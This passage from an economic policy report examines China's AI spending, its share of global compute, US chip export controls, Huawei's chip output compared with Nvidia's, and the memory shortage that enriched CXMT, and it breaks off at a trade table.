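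Chinese developers give up further income by publishing their models' weights, the numbers anyone needs to run a model on their own computers. Other companies began selling access to Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash within hours of its release in August 2026. Zhipu's share of the model's traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days, even though total use of the model grew. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

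Low revenue discourages investment even when loans are cheap. Suppose a data centre costs $1 billion and its equipment lasts five years. Its owner must earn $200 million a year, on top of running costs, to recover the money. Interest at 5% adds $50 million in the first year. If customers pay only $150 million above running costs, the owner loses $100 million that year. Even with an interest-free loan, the owner would lose $50 million. Plentiful savings can lower the interest, but the owner still needs enough revenue from customers to recover the $1 billion.

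By this measure, China's position is worse than America's. The seven companies' annualised revenue equals about 8 cents for each dollar of Chinese AI capex in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic alone earn about 13 cents for each dollar of American capex, and Google and Microsoft also sell AI services. But 13 cents is also low, and Rhodium concluded that the industries in both countries face the same basic problem of not generating enough cash to cover their expansion.

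Model developers' revenue understates the demand for computing. Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud and computing services rose 53% in the September quarter to 61 billion yuan, more than its capex of 50 billion. Much of that revenue comes from ordinary cloud services and most of it goes on running costs, so it does not show that the new data centres are profitable. But Zhipu's annualised revenue grew from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August, and Moonshot's K3 has a long waiting list. If growth continues near this pace, Wright's figure of $11 billion will soon be too low.

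For now, low revenue and scarce chips limit Chinese investment, and more foreign capital would not fix either problem. Alibaba's shares fell about 40% in 2026, partly because investors worried about its spending on AI and the cloud.

### How much lost foreign money could China replace?

State-owned investors put $6.0 billion less into China in 2025 than in 2024. Moody's estimates that leading Chinese technology companies spent about $65 billion on capex in 2025, according to Caixin Global. If, contrary to the evidence, the American boom caused the whole drop, all the money would have gone to AI infrastructure, and nobody in China replaced any of it, the loss would equal 9% of that spending. Rhodium's figures imply a 2025 total of about $68 billion, which gives the same percentage.

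Chinese AI capex is roughly doubling in 2026, and at that rate companies would make up even a 9% shortfall in about seven weeks.

The other assumptions matter too. On the narrower estimate of $1.4 billion for AI and digital companies, the loss was 2% of capex.

| Share of the loss that Chinese sources replace | All $6.0 billion meant for AI infrastructure | $1.4 billion meant for AI and digital companies |
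|---|---|---|
| 0% | $6.0 billion (9% of 2025 capex) | $1.4 billion (2%) |
| 50% | $3.0 billion (5%) | $0.7 billion (1%) |
| 90% | $0.6 billion (1%) | $0.1 billion (0.2%) |

For the large companies, the replacement share is probably above 90%. They have profits, reserves and access to state banks, and the sums are small next to their budgets. Alibaba's August share sale suggests how easily one investor can replace another. Sovereign funds and other long-term investors placed only $6 billion of the $28 billion in orders, according to The Standard's *Alibaba shares fall 8 percent after HK$80 billion Hong Kong share sale*. The remaining orders were still twice the size of the sale. But investors often order more than they expect to receive, and many of the others were presumably foreign too. If foreigners as a group had stayed away, Alibaba might have had to offer a larger discount or borrow.

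For start-ups, the share of foreign money that China could replace is harder to judge and depends on the stock market. If investors were as eager as they were in 2026, Chinese technology companies and state funds could probably replace most of the money that foreign investors withdrew, perhaps 60% to 90%. Fundraising by the four leading developers rose by about $25 billion, four times the total fall in state-owned investment in 2025, though an unknown part of that $25 billion came from foreign investors.

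In a slump the share could fall below half. Chinese investors would become cautious along with foreign ones, and Alibaba would have less cash to spare for competitors. Beijing might then rescue a few companies it considers essential and let others fail. A start-up without that support would cut its spending on rented compute first, so the loss of foreign money could slow the development of some Chinese models even while the large companies kept building data centres.

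## What limits China's supply of AI chips?

Export controls limit China's supply of AI chips much more than a lack of money does. They prevent Chinese companies from buying the best foreign chips and Chinese factories from making equally good ones. They have also created a shortage of high-bandwidth memory that will probably last until at least 2028. Beijing has reduced the chip supply further by holding back American chips that Washington had approved for sale.

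### China's share of the world's compute

Estimates of China's share of AI compute range from about 5% to 14%, mainly because they count different chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) puts 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. It uses customs records and production data, so it measures where chips are. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) measures who owns them, and finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while Google owned about 25%.

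A Microsoft data centre in Malaysia counts towards Malaysia's share of compute when measured by location and America's when measured by ownership. Neither method counts its chips towards China's share, even if ByteDance rents all of them.

The ownership estimate also leaves out smuggled chips. Customs records can reveal some of them. For example, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

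ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts each source of Chinese compute separately. The table compares the running total with 20 million H100e, Epoch AI's figure for all the compute sold by leading chip designers.

| Source of China's compute | H100e | Running total as a share of 20 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 463,000 | 2% |
| Huawei chips | 701,000 | 6% |
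| Chips from other Chinese makers | 204,000 | 7% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 9% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 14% |

Epoch AI's ownership estimate covers only legal purchases and Huawei chips, which come to 6%. Adding the other chips inside China gives 9%, close to the import estimate. The estimates agree partly because ChinaTalk took many of its numbers from Epoch AI. The figures for smuggled and rented chips are very uncertain, and ChinaTalk's total ranges from 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100e, or 9% to 24%.

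### Controls on finished chips

In October 2022 the US government banned sales to China of any AI chip at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire says the ban was meant to make it harder for China to gather the huge numbers of chips needed to develop and run AI models at scale. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, supports the controls.

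The first version of the US export controls had a large gap. It restricted only chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the links and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. Chinese customers bought about 238,000 of them in a year, by ChinaTalk's count. DeepSeek used H800s for its V3 and R1 models, according to Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*.

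In October 2023 the US tightened its export limits to cover chips designed to fall just below them, according to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has about 15% of the arithmetic performance of its H200. The H20 kept fast memory, so it runs models better than its arithmetic performance suggests.

Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before Washington restricted those too in April 2025. Those chips provide only 224,000 H100e of compute. The same number of H200s would have provided about 1.5 million H100e, more than all the compute China had obtained from legal imports and its own chipmakers. Customers would have bought fewer H200s because they cost more, but the rule still kept China from getting a great deal of compute that its companies could evidently have paid for.

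A rule of 19 November 2026 extended the controls to rented chips. Overseas companies now need a licence to lease large amounts of Nvidia computing power to Chinese customers, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*.

### Controls on chipmaking equipment

The ban on finished chips would affect China less if it could make good substitutes. Chipmakers use light to print circuits onto silicon discs called wafers. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced printing machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. BOFIT notes that ASML restricts exports of its high-end machines to China, and that the United States and Japan have also tightened their rules on chipmaking technology.

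SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, has to use older machines and print the finest layers in several passes. This is slower, costs more and limits how small the circuits can be. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors, the switches that do the calculating, into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to fit about 20% more and doubts that China will have its own advanced printing machines before 2030.

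A chipmaker can compensate by making each chip larger, but larger chips are more likely to contain a flaw. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work. At the same density of flaws, only 12% of chips measuring 800 square millimetres would work.

Huawei seems to have chosen smaller pieces for this reason. The Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, has two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, while those in the newer Ascend 950 are about 400. If flaws are as common as in Epoch AI's example, about 18% of the larger pieces and 35% of the smaller ones would work, so Huawei would get about twice as much working silicon from each wafer. But smaller pieces make a weaker chip, and the 950 has a lower rated performance than the 910C. McGuire takes this as a sign that SMIC struggles to make powerful AI chips in large numbers.

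US rules also bar Huawei from having its AI chips made abroad. Huawei evaded the rules for a time, and TSMC illicitly made nearly three million pieces of silicon for Huawei's Ascend chips in 2023 and 2024, according to McGuire. Some of the growth in Huawei's output therefore came from a Taiwanese factory rather than from progress in China.

SMIC plans to double its capacity for this class of chip in 2026 and is running trials of a more advanced process, according to the newsletter AI Central. For now, extra processors are of limited use to Huawei because it can't get enough memory for them.

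### The memory shortage

In December 2024 the United States also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. Chinese companies had anticipated this and stockpiled about 13 million stacks, mostly from Samsung. Huawei's Ascend 910C needs the equivalent of eight stacks, and Epoch AI estimates the stockpile was enough for one to two million chips. Epoch expects Huawei to use up the remainder in 2026.

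After that, Huawei will depend mainly on CXMT, China's largest memory maker, which has only recently begun to produce HBM in volume. CXMT devoted 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis expects that to reach 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Huawei will have to share this supply with other Chinese chip designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba.

The shortage already determines which chips Huawei makes. In Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, Huawei produces 1.5 million Ascend chips:

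- 750,000 use slower memory that is easier to obtain in China;
- 430,000 use stockpiled HBM or HBM smuggled in during 2025;
- 240,000 use Chinese HBM;
- 80,000 use HBM smuggled in during 2026.

Only about one chip in six therefore has Chinese HBM. The version with slower memory suits processing a user's request, which requires a lot of arithmetic, but is less suited to generating the answer, which requires constantly reading from memory.

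### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

Huawei's 1.5 million chips compare with 5.9 million from Nvidia in 2026. The average Huawei chip is rated at 0.59 H100e and the average Nvidia chip at 3.9 H100e. Huawei's total is therefore 880,000 H100e and Nvidia's is 23 million:

**(1.5 million ÷ 5.9 million) × (0.59 ÷ 3.9) ≈ 0.25 × 0.15 ≈ 3.8%**

Huawei makes one-quarter as many chips as Nvidia, each with about one-seventh of the performance. Within Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, Huawei produces at most 6% as much compute as Nvidia. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes about 80% of China's AI compute, in which case all Chinese chipmakers would produce about 1.1 million H100e, or 5% of Nvidia's total.

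Other estimates are similar or lower. McGuire calculated in December 2025 that Huawei would reach about 4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 if it made two million chips, twice the number he thought likely. Feith, in a text on the Hudson Institute's website, cites an Institute for Progress estimate of 1–2%, relative to all American AI chips rather than Nvidia's alone.

A single American data centre can hold more compute than Huawei produces in a year. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds 81,000 H100 equivalents, or 7% of the compute at Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. This implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100 equivalents.

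If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much computing performance from each gigabyte, which together give it a lead of nearly 200 to 1. By 2028, its lead in memory should shrink to 11 to 1, but its lead in performance per gigabyte should grow to about 9 to 1, leaving an overall lead of roughly 100 to 1. Huawei's output would still grow, to about 1 million H100e a year.

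The 1% figure is better read as a lower bound than as a forecast because it leaves out smuggled HBM and chips that use slower memory. The slower-memory chips make up half of Huawei's production in 2026. Huawei's published plans do not include more of them after 2026, but the company could change that if HBM stays scarce.

Huawei's best way to compensate for weak chips is to link more of them together. It already sells a system of 384 chips and plans one with 8,192, while Nvidia's standard system has 72. Linking chips can help Huawei run a large model, but it doesn't increase the number of chips the company can make.

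### What a dollar buys in chips

Huawei's chips are cheaper than Nvidia's, but they do less arithmetic per second for each dollar spent. The table uses Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia's B300 and Huawei's Ascend 950DT, the version with HBM. One TFLOPS is a trillion arithmetic operations per second. Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can read its memory.

| | Nvidia B300 | Huawei Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|
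| Rated performance | 13,500 TFLOPS | 2,000 TFLOPS |
| Memory bandwidth | 8,000 GB per second | 4,000 GB per second |
| Approximate price | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Performance per dollar | 0.34 TFLOPS | 0.10 TFLOPS |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 0.2 GB per second | 0.2 GB per second |

Nvidia's B300 costs twice as much as Huawei's 950DT and has nearly seven times the arithmetic performance, but only twice the memory bandwidth. Per dollar, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic performance and the same memory bandwidth.

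The measure that matters depends on the task. When a model generates an answer, the chip's arithmetic units often wait for data from memory, so memory bandwidth limits the speed. Training a model uses the arithmetic units more fully, which favours Nvidia.

Huawei's 950DT matches Nvidia's chip on bandwidth per dollar if Epoch AI's assumed price for the 950DT is right. At $25,000, the 950DT would offer 20% less bandwidth per dollar than Nvidia's chip.

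Rated performance also overstates how well Huawei's chips work in practice, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. According to McGuire, DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, although its rated performance is 77% of the H100's. When DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

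Cheaper construction offsets only part of the extra cost of using Chinese chips. Suppose an American data centre costs $10 billion, with $6 billion for AI hardware and $4 billion for construction, the split in ChinaTalk's earlier example. If hardware costs rise in line with chip costs, matching its rated performance with 950DTs would take about $20.4 billion of hardware. With construction 40% cheaper, the Chinese data centre would cost $22.8 billion in total. Matching the American centre's memory bandwidth instead would cost only $8.4 billion in total. Both Chinese totals are too low because the extra chips would need more space and power, but they suggest that a Chinese company pays far more than an American one to train a model on domestic chips, and perhaps about the same to run it.

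Chip performance could also explain much of why China trails the US further in compute than in spending. China's AI capex is about 17% of America's. If both countries spent the same share on chips, and the US got 3.4 times as much performance per dollar, China would add about 5% as much rated compute as the US. A larger budget would not close this gap in the short run, because the memory shortage limits how many chips Huawei can make at any price.

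### The H20 and H200 decisions

American chips could have filled part of the gap. From 2025 onwards, Washington and Beijing took turns blocking them.

The US government restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and later relented, but the Chinese government pressed Chinese technology companies not to buy from Nvidia. H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call. Nvidia's total revenue that quarter was $57 billion, according to Nvidia's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

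On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales to China of the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power. The detailed rule followed in January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* explains that officials would judge each application separately. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers or reduce those customers' supply. The US government would also take 25% of the revenue.

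The two governments then set conditions that Chinese companies could not meet at the same time. Washington required the chips to stay inside China, while Beijing told companies to use Nvidia chips only in their overseas operations, according to AI Central. In April the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Nvidia had still earned nothing from H200 sales to China.

Chinese companies wanted the chips. Nvidia and AMD applied to export 3.4 million, and the US government approved nearly 880,000, according to Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. Tencent received approval for all 150,000 chips it requested, and Alibaba for 75,000 of about 950,000. Alibaba and ByteDance had also suggested changes to the US government's draft conditions through Nvidia, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to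 US* (2026).

In July 2026 Beijing told leading AI companies that they could buy a limited number of H200s if they explained how many they needed and why. The total might be below 200,000, according to *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026). In *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026), analysts said Beijing wanted to ease a temporary shortage of training chips while keeping self-sufficiency as its goal. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible in mid-July.

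ByteDance and Tencent received their first Nvidia H200 chips in August. The US allowed each company up to about 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Hong Kong, the main alternative, lacked the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

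By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. On the mainland, the price of a server with eight H200s had roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan ($900,000).

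The figure of 600,000 comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to October and less than $1 billion in the quarter before. If those sales covered all 600,000 chips, each chip sold for under $6,000, far too little for an H200. Presumably, either most of the chips are unsold or the figure is too high.

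On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s and related products to China, including those with American licences. It did not explain why or say whether shipments would resume.

The US and Chinese governments both restricted supply. The US did not approve about 2.5 million of the chips that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, although companies may have asked for more than they expected to get. China's reported ceiling would exclude about 680,000 more. If the Hong Kong figure is right, the chips waiting there amount to about 600,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), or two-thirds of Huawei's output for 2026.

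McGuire thought Beijing was almost certainly refusing the H20 to obtain better chips. That is now less likely to be the whole explanation, because Washington has since offered a much better chip and Beijing still kept most of those chips out. A desire to protect demand for Huawei and other domestic suppliers explains this behaviour better, although Beijing may also be hoping for newer Nvidia chips.

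### Do the controls slow China or speed up its chip industry?

Supporters of export controls point to Huawei's small output. Epoch AI attributes much of Huawei's disadvantage to controls that limit how many chips it can make and how well each one performs. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* finds that controls constrain China throughout the supply chain and that the country is many years from making globally competitive AI chips on its own.

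McGuire goes further, arguing that the lack of chips is the main reason Chinese cloud companies spend so little. This is the reverse of OpenAI's argument that low investment limits the supply of chips. But McGuire relied partly on a Goldman Sachs projection that Chinese capex would stay roughly level until 2027. Rhodium Group instead expects it to double in 2026, which would be rapid growth despite the chip shortage.

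Critics of US export controls argue that the controls give Chinese companies a reason to buy and improve domestic chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that selling to China keeps Chinese customers reliant on American technology, according to The Straits Times' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. An article in American Affairs says competition with the United States is increasing pressure on China's toolmakers to supply a fully domestic AI industry. According to Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*, China needs enough domestic compute to keep its AI work going, but doesn't need to match Nvidia on every measure.

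Export controls could eventually help Huawei, according to Epoch AI. As the controls push more work onto Huawei's Ascend chips, the companies using them find faults in Huawei's software. Huawei fixes the faults, which makes the chips more useful, and more companies adopt them. Nvidia improved its own software in a similar way. For Huawei, this process has barely begun, and Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can.

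Jin and colleagues offer statistical evidence that Chinese developers reacted to the controls. Around major US policy announcements, developers copied the average Chinese language-model project to work on it 0.143 more times per week, compared with 0.012 more for the average American project. Chinese research also shifted towards methods that need less compute. These results concern software, not chip production, and other events may have contributed, such as the release of ChatGPT, which came less than two months after the October 2022 controls and drew many more developers to language models.

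China was already supporting its chip industry before the controls, contrary to what the strongest claims that they backfired assume. Jin and colleagues note that technological self-reliance was already a priority in the five-year plan that began in 2016. Beijing's treatment of the H200 also suggests that it would protect Huawei from American competition even if Washington removed every restriction. The controls probably did make Chinese companies more willing to cooperate, because relying on a supplier that Washington can cut off is risky.

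The growth in Huawei's production is also weak evidence that the export controls have backfired. Output nearly doubled, from 800,000 chips in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026, but about a third of the 2026 chips use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. For the rest of this decade, the controls will probably take away far more compute from China than they add by spurring domestic production. That could change in the 2030s, because Huawei plans to stack layers of circuitry in its AI chips from 2030, which would make SMIC's older process less of a handicap. Much of the equipment it needs for this is outside the export controls.

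### If American spending stood still

American spending has widened the gap in compute, but mainly by adding chips in the United States. Nvidia sold about 4.5 million chips in 2025. If 80% were from its Blackwell generation, rated at about 2.5 H100 equivalents (H100e) each, and the rest were equal to an H100, the total was about 10 million H100e. If chip purchases had stopped growing after 2025, Nvidia's annual sales would have stayed near that level.

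If Nvidia's output had stayed at that level in 2026, it would have been 11 times Huawei's instead of 26 times. If customers had again bought 4.5 million chips, but the better 2026 models, Nvidia's output would have been 20 times Huawei's. So about 40% to 75% of the ratio would have remained even if purchases had not grown. The share would probably be higher if only American spending had stopped growing, because Nvidia also sells to other countries.

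Huawei's output would have been 880,000 H100e in each case. American buyers would have left TSMC and HBM makers with spare capacity, but US rules would still have stopped Huawei from using it. Allowing exports of three million H200s, fewer than Nvidia and AMD asked to export, would have made a much larger difference, giving China more than three times as much compute as Huawei made in 2026.

Slower American spending would not close the gap later in the decade either. Epoch AI considered an optimistic case in which China increases its HBM production 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. In that case, if Nvidia's output stopped growing in 2028, it would still be about seven times Huawei's in 2030.

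## Does American demand leave less for Chinese buyers, or enrich Chinese suppliers?

American demand has made ordinary memory chips more expensive for Chinese companies, but it has probably reduced their supply of AI chips only slightly. In early 2026, Nvidia reportedly moved factory capacity away from chips meant for China, mainly because it could not count on delivering them. The memory shortage has also made CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, the country's most valuable listed company.

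### TSMC's capacity

After TSMC has made a processor, packaging joins it to its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and both steps have limited capacity. The Institute for Progress report *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) points out that a weaker chip made for China uses wafers, packaging and HBM that could go into a better chip for an American customer. A large American order could likewise displace a Chinese one.

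According to Taipei Times' *Nvidia to expand capacity through next year* (2026), Huang said in June that capacity was "tight all over the supply chain", although Nvidia had doubled its own for the second half of the year.

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had stopped making H200s for China and switched the TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin, its next generation of AI hardware. Reuters could not immediately confirm the report (Tanna, *Nvidia detiene la producción de chips H200 destinados a China*). If the report is right, this is the clearest case of capacity moving from China to other customers.

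The lack of sales to China explains Nvidia's decision to stop making H200s for that market better than American demand does. 정 reports in *엔비디아, 中수출용 H200 생산중단…차세대 ‘베라루빈’ 전환* that Nvidia already had 250,000 H200s in stock, and attributes the switch to delayed US licences and possible Chinese restrictions. In late February, Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, had told investors that the company had approval to sell small quantities but had earned nothing from them and did not know whether China would let them in. With that many chips unsold, Nvidia had good reason to stop making more, regardless of American demand.

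The H20 had sold poorly for similar reasons. In August 2025 Kress expected $2 billion to $5 billion of H20 sales in the next quarter if political problems eased, and said Nvidia could supply more if it received more orders, according to Capital Brief's *Nvidia beats earnings, launches US$60b buyback but shares fall*. Actual sales that quarter were about $50 million.

American demand made it easier for Nvidia to give up on China, because other customers wanted the capacity. Demand from other customers helped Nvidia again in November 2026, when Washington restricted Chinese customers' rental of advanced chips abroad. The investment bank Jefferies thought the new rules could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the next year. Kress said they would not affect revenue because Nvidia had such a large backlog of orders for Vera Rubin and other advanced chips, according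 to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Strong demand elsewhere therefore makes export controls less costly for Nvidia, and perhaps easier for Washington to impose.

The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong in November are further evidence that capacity was not the main limit. If that figure and the March figure of 250,000 are both right, Nvidia found at least 350,000 more H200s for China after the reported halt, and must have restarted production or used chips meant for other customers. Beijing's import limits explain the jump in H200 server prices on the mainland better than American bids do.

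An earlier shortage is harder to explain. Zafar's *NVIDIA’s H20 China GPUs Face Production Woes* reports that the Chinese server maker H3C warned customers in early 2025 that H20 stocks were tight. American orders may have contributed, but Chinese companies were also rushing to buy. China and Hong Kong imported $18.7 billion of servers, graphics cards and related parts in March 2025, more than twice as much as in February, according to the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data*. H3C's customers may have been competing mainly with other Chinese buyers.

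### The GAIN AI Act

Some members of Congress want a law that gives American companies the first chance to buy scarce AI chips. The GAIN AI Act, from the Republican senator Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren, would have required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to any country, including allies. To get a licence, a chipmaker would have had to certify that it had first offered the chips to American customers and had no backlog of American orders. The export could not delay American deliveries or reduce the factory capacity available for them, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction': Nvidia blasts proposed US bill* (2025). The chipmaker also could not give foreign buyers better prices or terms than American ones.

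Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that chips were scarce worldwide, so every advanced chip sold abroad was one Americans could not use. Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve others and that the GAIN AI Act addressed "a problem that does not exist", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says we never deprive American customers*. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* agreed with Nvidia, citing its statement, and called the bill protectionist.

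Nvidia has made conflicting statements about whether American demand leaves fewer chips for Chinese buyers. On a 2025 earnings call, Huang described a market where "everything is sold out", including H100s and H200s. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says its H100 H200 GPUs are not sold out*, the company then denied that those chips were sold out and said that making H20s for China did not affect the supply of H100s and H200s. In November, Nvidia (2025) announced that "cloud GPUs are sold out".

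Both statements can be true if cloud companies had rented out all their GPUs while Nvidia could still deliver new ones on schedule. But Huang's June 2026 remark about tight capacity makes Nvidia's objection to the bill weaker than it was in 2025. If Nvidia was right that there was no shortage, American purchases were not leaving China with fewer chips.

The GAIN AI Act passed the Senate in October 2025, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026), but Congress dropped it from that year's defence law after Nvidia and the White House opposed it. Senator Banks now backs the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. A House committee approved an earlier version of that bill 42 to 2 in January 2026, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

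Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Overwatch Act to the next defence bill, which Congress still had to pass. At a Senate hearing that week, Huang said the highest-end chips should go to American companies. Banks replied that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against a bill meant to ensure that.

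The January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), already sets a similar priority. It protects American orders from delay and requires exporters to certify that they will not divert factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users.

Under this rule, American spending could reduce China's supply without raising the price. If American companies ordered enough chips to fill TSMC's factories, an exporter could no longer truthfully certify that new production for China did not reduce the supply to American companies. But the rule also limits China to half the number of H200s shipped to American users, so another 100,000 shipped to them would raise China's limit by 50,000. Which effect is larger depends on whether Americans order H200s or newer chips.

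In practice, neither condition seems to have been the tightest limit, because Beijing kept out most of the chips that Washington approved.

### Ordinary memory

Chinese companies can still buy ordinary memory, but American demand has clearly raised what they pay for it. Servers use DRAM to hold the data they are working on and flash to keep data when the power is off. HBM is a faster form of DRAM, so the same companies make both.

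Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron have moved production from ordinary DRAM to HBM, which earns more, leaving less ordinary DRAM for everyone. Most of the HBM goes into AI chips that China cannot buy, and American companies are the largest customers for those chips. American orders for Nvidia chips can therefore raise the price Chinese companies pay for server memory.

CXMT's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 8.4 times as high as a year earlier, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT reports quarterly profit after Asia's biggest IPO this year* (2026). Even if CXMT had sold twice as much memory, its average price would have had to quadruple to produce that revenue. Some of the increase may come from selling more expensive products, such as server memory.

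Chinese companies face the higher prices even when they buy from a Chinese supplier. Tencent and ByteDance were ordering server memory from CXMT by July 2026, according to *Can China's memory chip giant CXMT keep thriving after IPO* (Liu, 2026). But CXMT refused requests for discounts even from Huawei, according to *The Curious Case of CXMT* (Republic World, 2026). Foreign companies may also compete for CXMT's output. Apple was reportedly in talks to buy from CXMT and YMTC, China's main maker of flash memory, for devices it sells in China.

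Higher memory prices do not necessarily mean fewer AI servers in China. A company with only 10,000 AI chips needs just enough ordinary memory for those chips, and would probably pay more for it rather than leave them idle. The extra cost is more likely to reduce the company's other spending or fall on makers of phones and computers. That could change if AI chips became easier to get. There is no good public evidence on whether Chinese buyers wait longer for memory than American ones.

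### CXMT's windfall

The same high prices have made CXMT rich:

| | First nine months of 2025 | First nine months of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 32 billion yuan | 269 billion yuan ($40 billion) |
| Net profit | −5 billion yuan | 132 billion yuan ($20 billion) |
| Cash from operations | 13 billion yuan | 255 billion yuan ($38 billion) |

The $38 billion of cash is more than six times the fall in state-owned investors' spending in China in 2025, and over a quarter of Rhodium's estimate for all Chinese AI infrastructure spending in 2026. CXMT's gross margin reached 89.5% in the third quarter, meaning that memory it sold for 100 yuan cost about 10.50 yuan to make.

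CXMT also raised 66.6 billion yuan (about $10 billion) from investors in its July share sale in Shanghai, including proceeds from extra shares sold because demand was high, according to Bloomberg's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT's sales soar almost 10-fold amid memory crunch*. The expected total at the start of July was $4.3 billion, according to Liu.

YMTC has benefited too. A notice in The Wire China's *Scoring the AI Race, a Year after the DeepSeek Shock* describes it as "riding the AI boom to a record IPO". It is unclear how much YMTC has gained, or how much of that gain comes from American demand.

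China as a whole probably loses from high memory prices, because CXMT had less than 8% of the world DRAM market in late 2025 and China uses far more than that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that higher prices add $100 billion to the world's DRAM bill, and that China buys 25% of the DRAM and makes 8%. Chinese buyers would then pay an extra $25 billion, while CXMT would earn an extra $8 billion, much of it from Chinese customers.

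The effect on AI could still be positive in the long run, because CXMT, the company that benefits, is also the one that has to solve China's HBM shortage. It is building factories in Beijing, Shanghai and Hefei that could eventually double its capacity to about 600,000 wafers a month. CXMT also planned to begin limited production of HBM3E, a recent type of HBM, by the end of 2026.

Money will not solve all of CXMT's problems with HBM. Only 20% to 30% of its HBM3E chips work, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix, according to The Standard. Congress may also tighten the controls on chipmaking equipment in the next defence bill. High prices could even slow CXMT's move into HBM, because wafers used for HBM can't be used for ordinary memory, which is very profitable. Beijing may push the company to make HBM anyway.

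CXMT's windfall also depends on the boom continuing. Its shares fell 32% between their August peak and late October as investors worried about how long AI spending would last. A slump in American AI data center construction would probably make memory cheaper for ByteDance and leave CXMT with less money for new factories.

### Servers and power equipment

Trade data for servers provide some evidence that American buyers displaced others, but the cause is uncertain. *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, by Federal Reserve economists de Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026), tracks trade in servers, graphics cards and related parts. World trade in these goods reached $272 billion in the first half of 2025, 65% more than a year earlier. The table adds up the monthly figures for the two largest importers.

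| Imports | United States | China and Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
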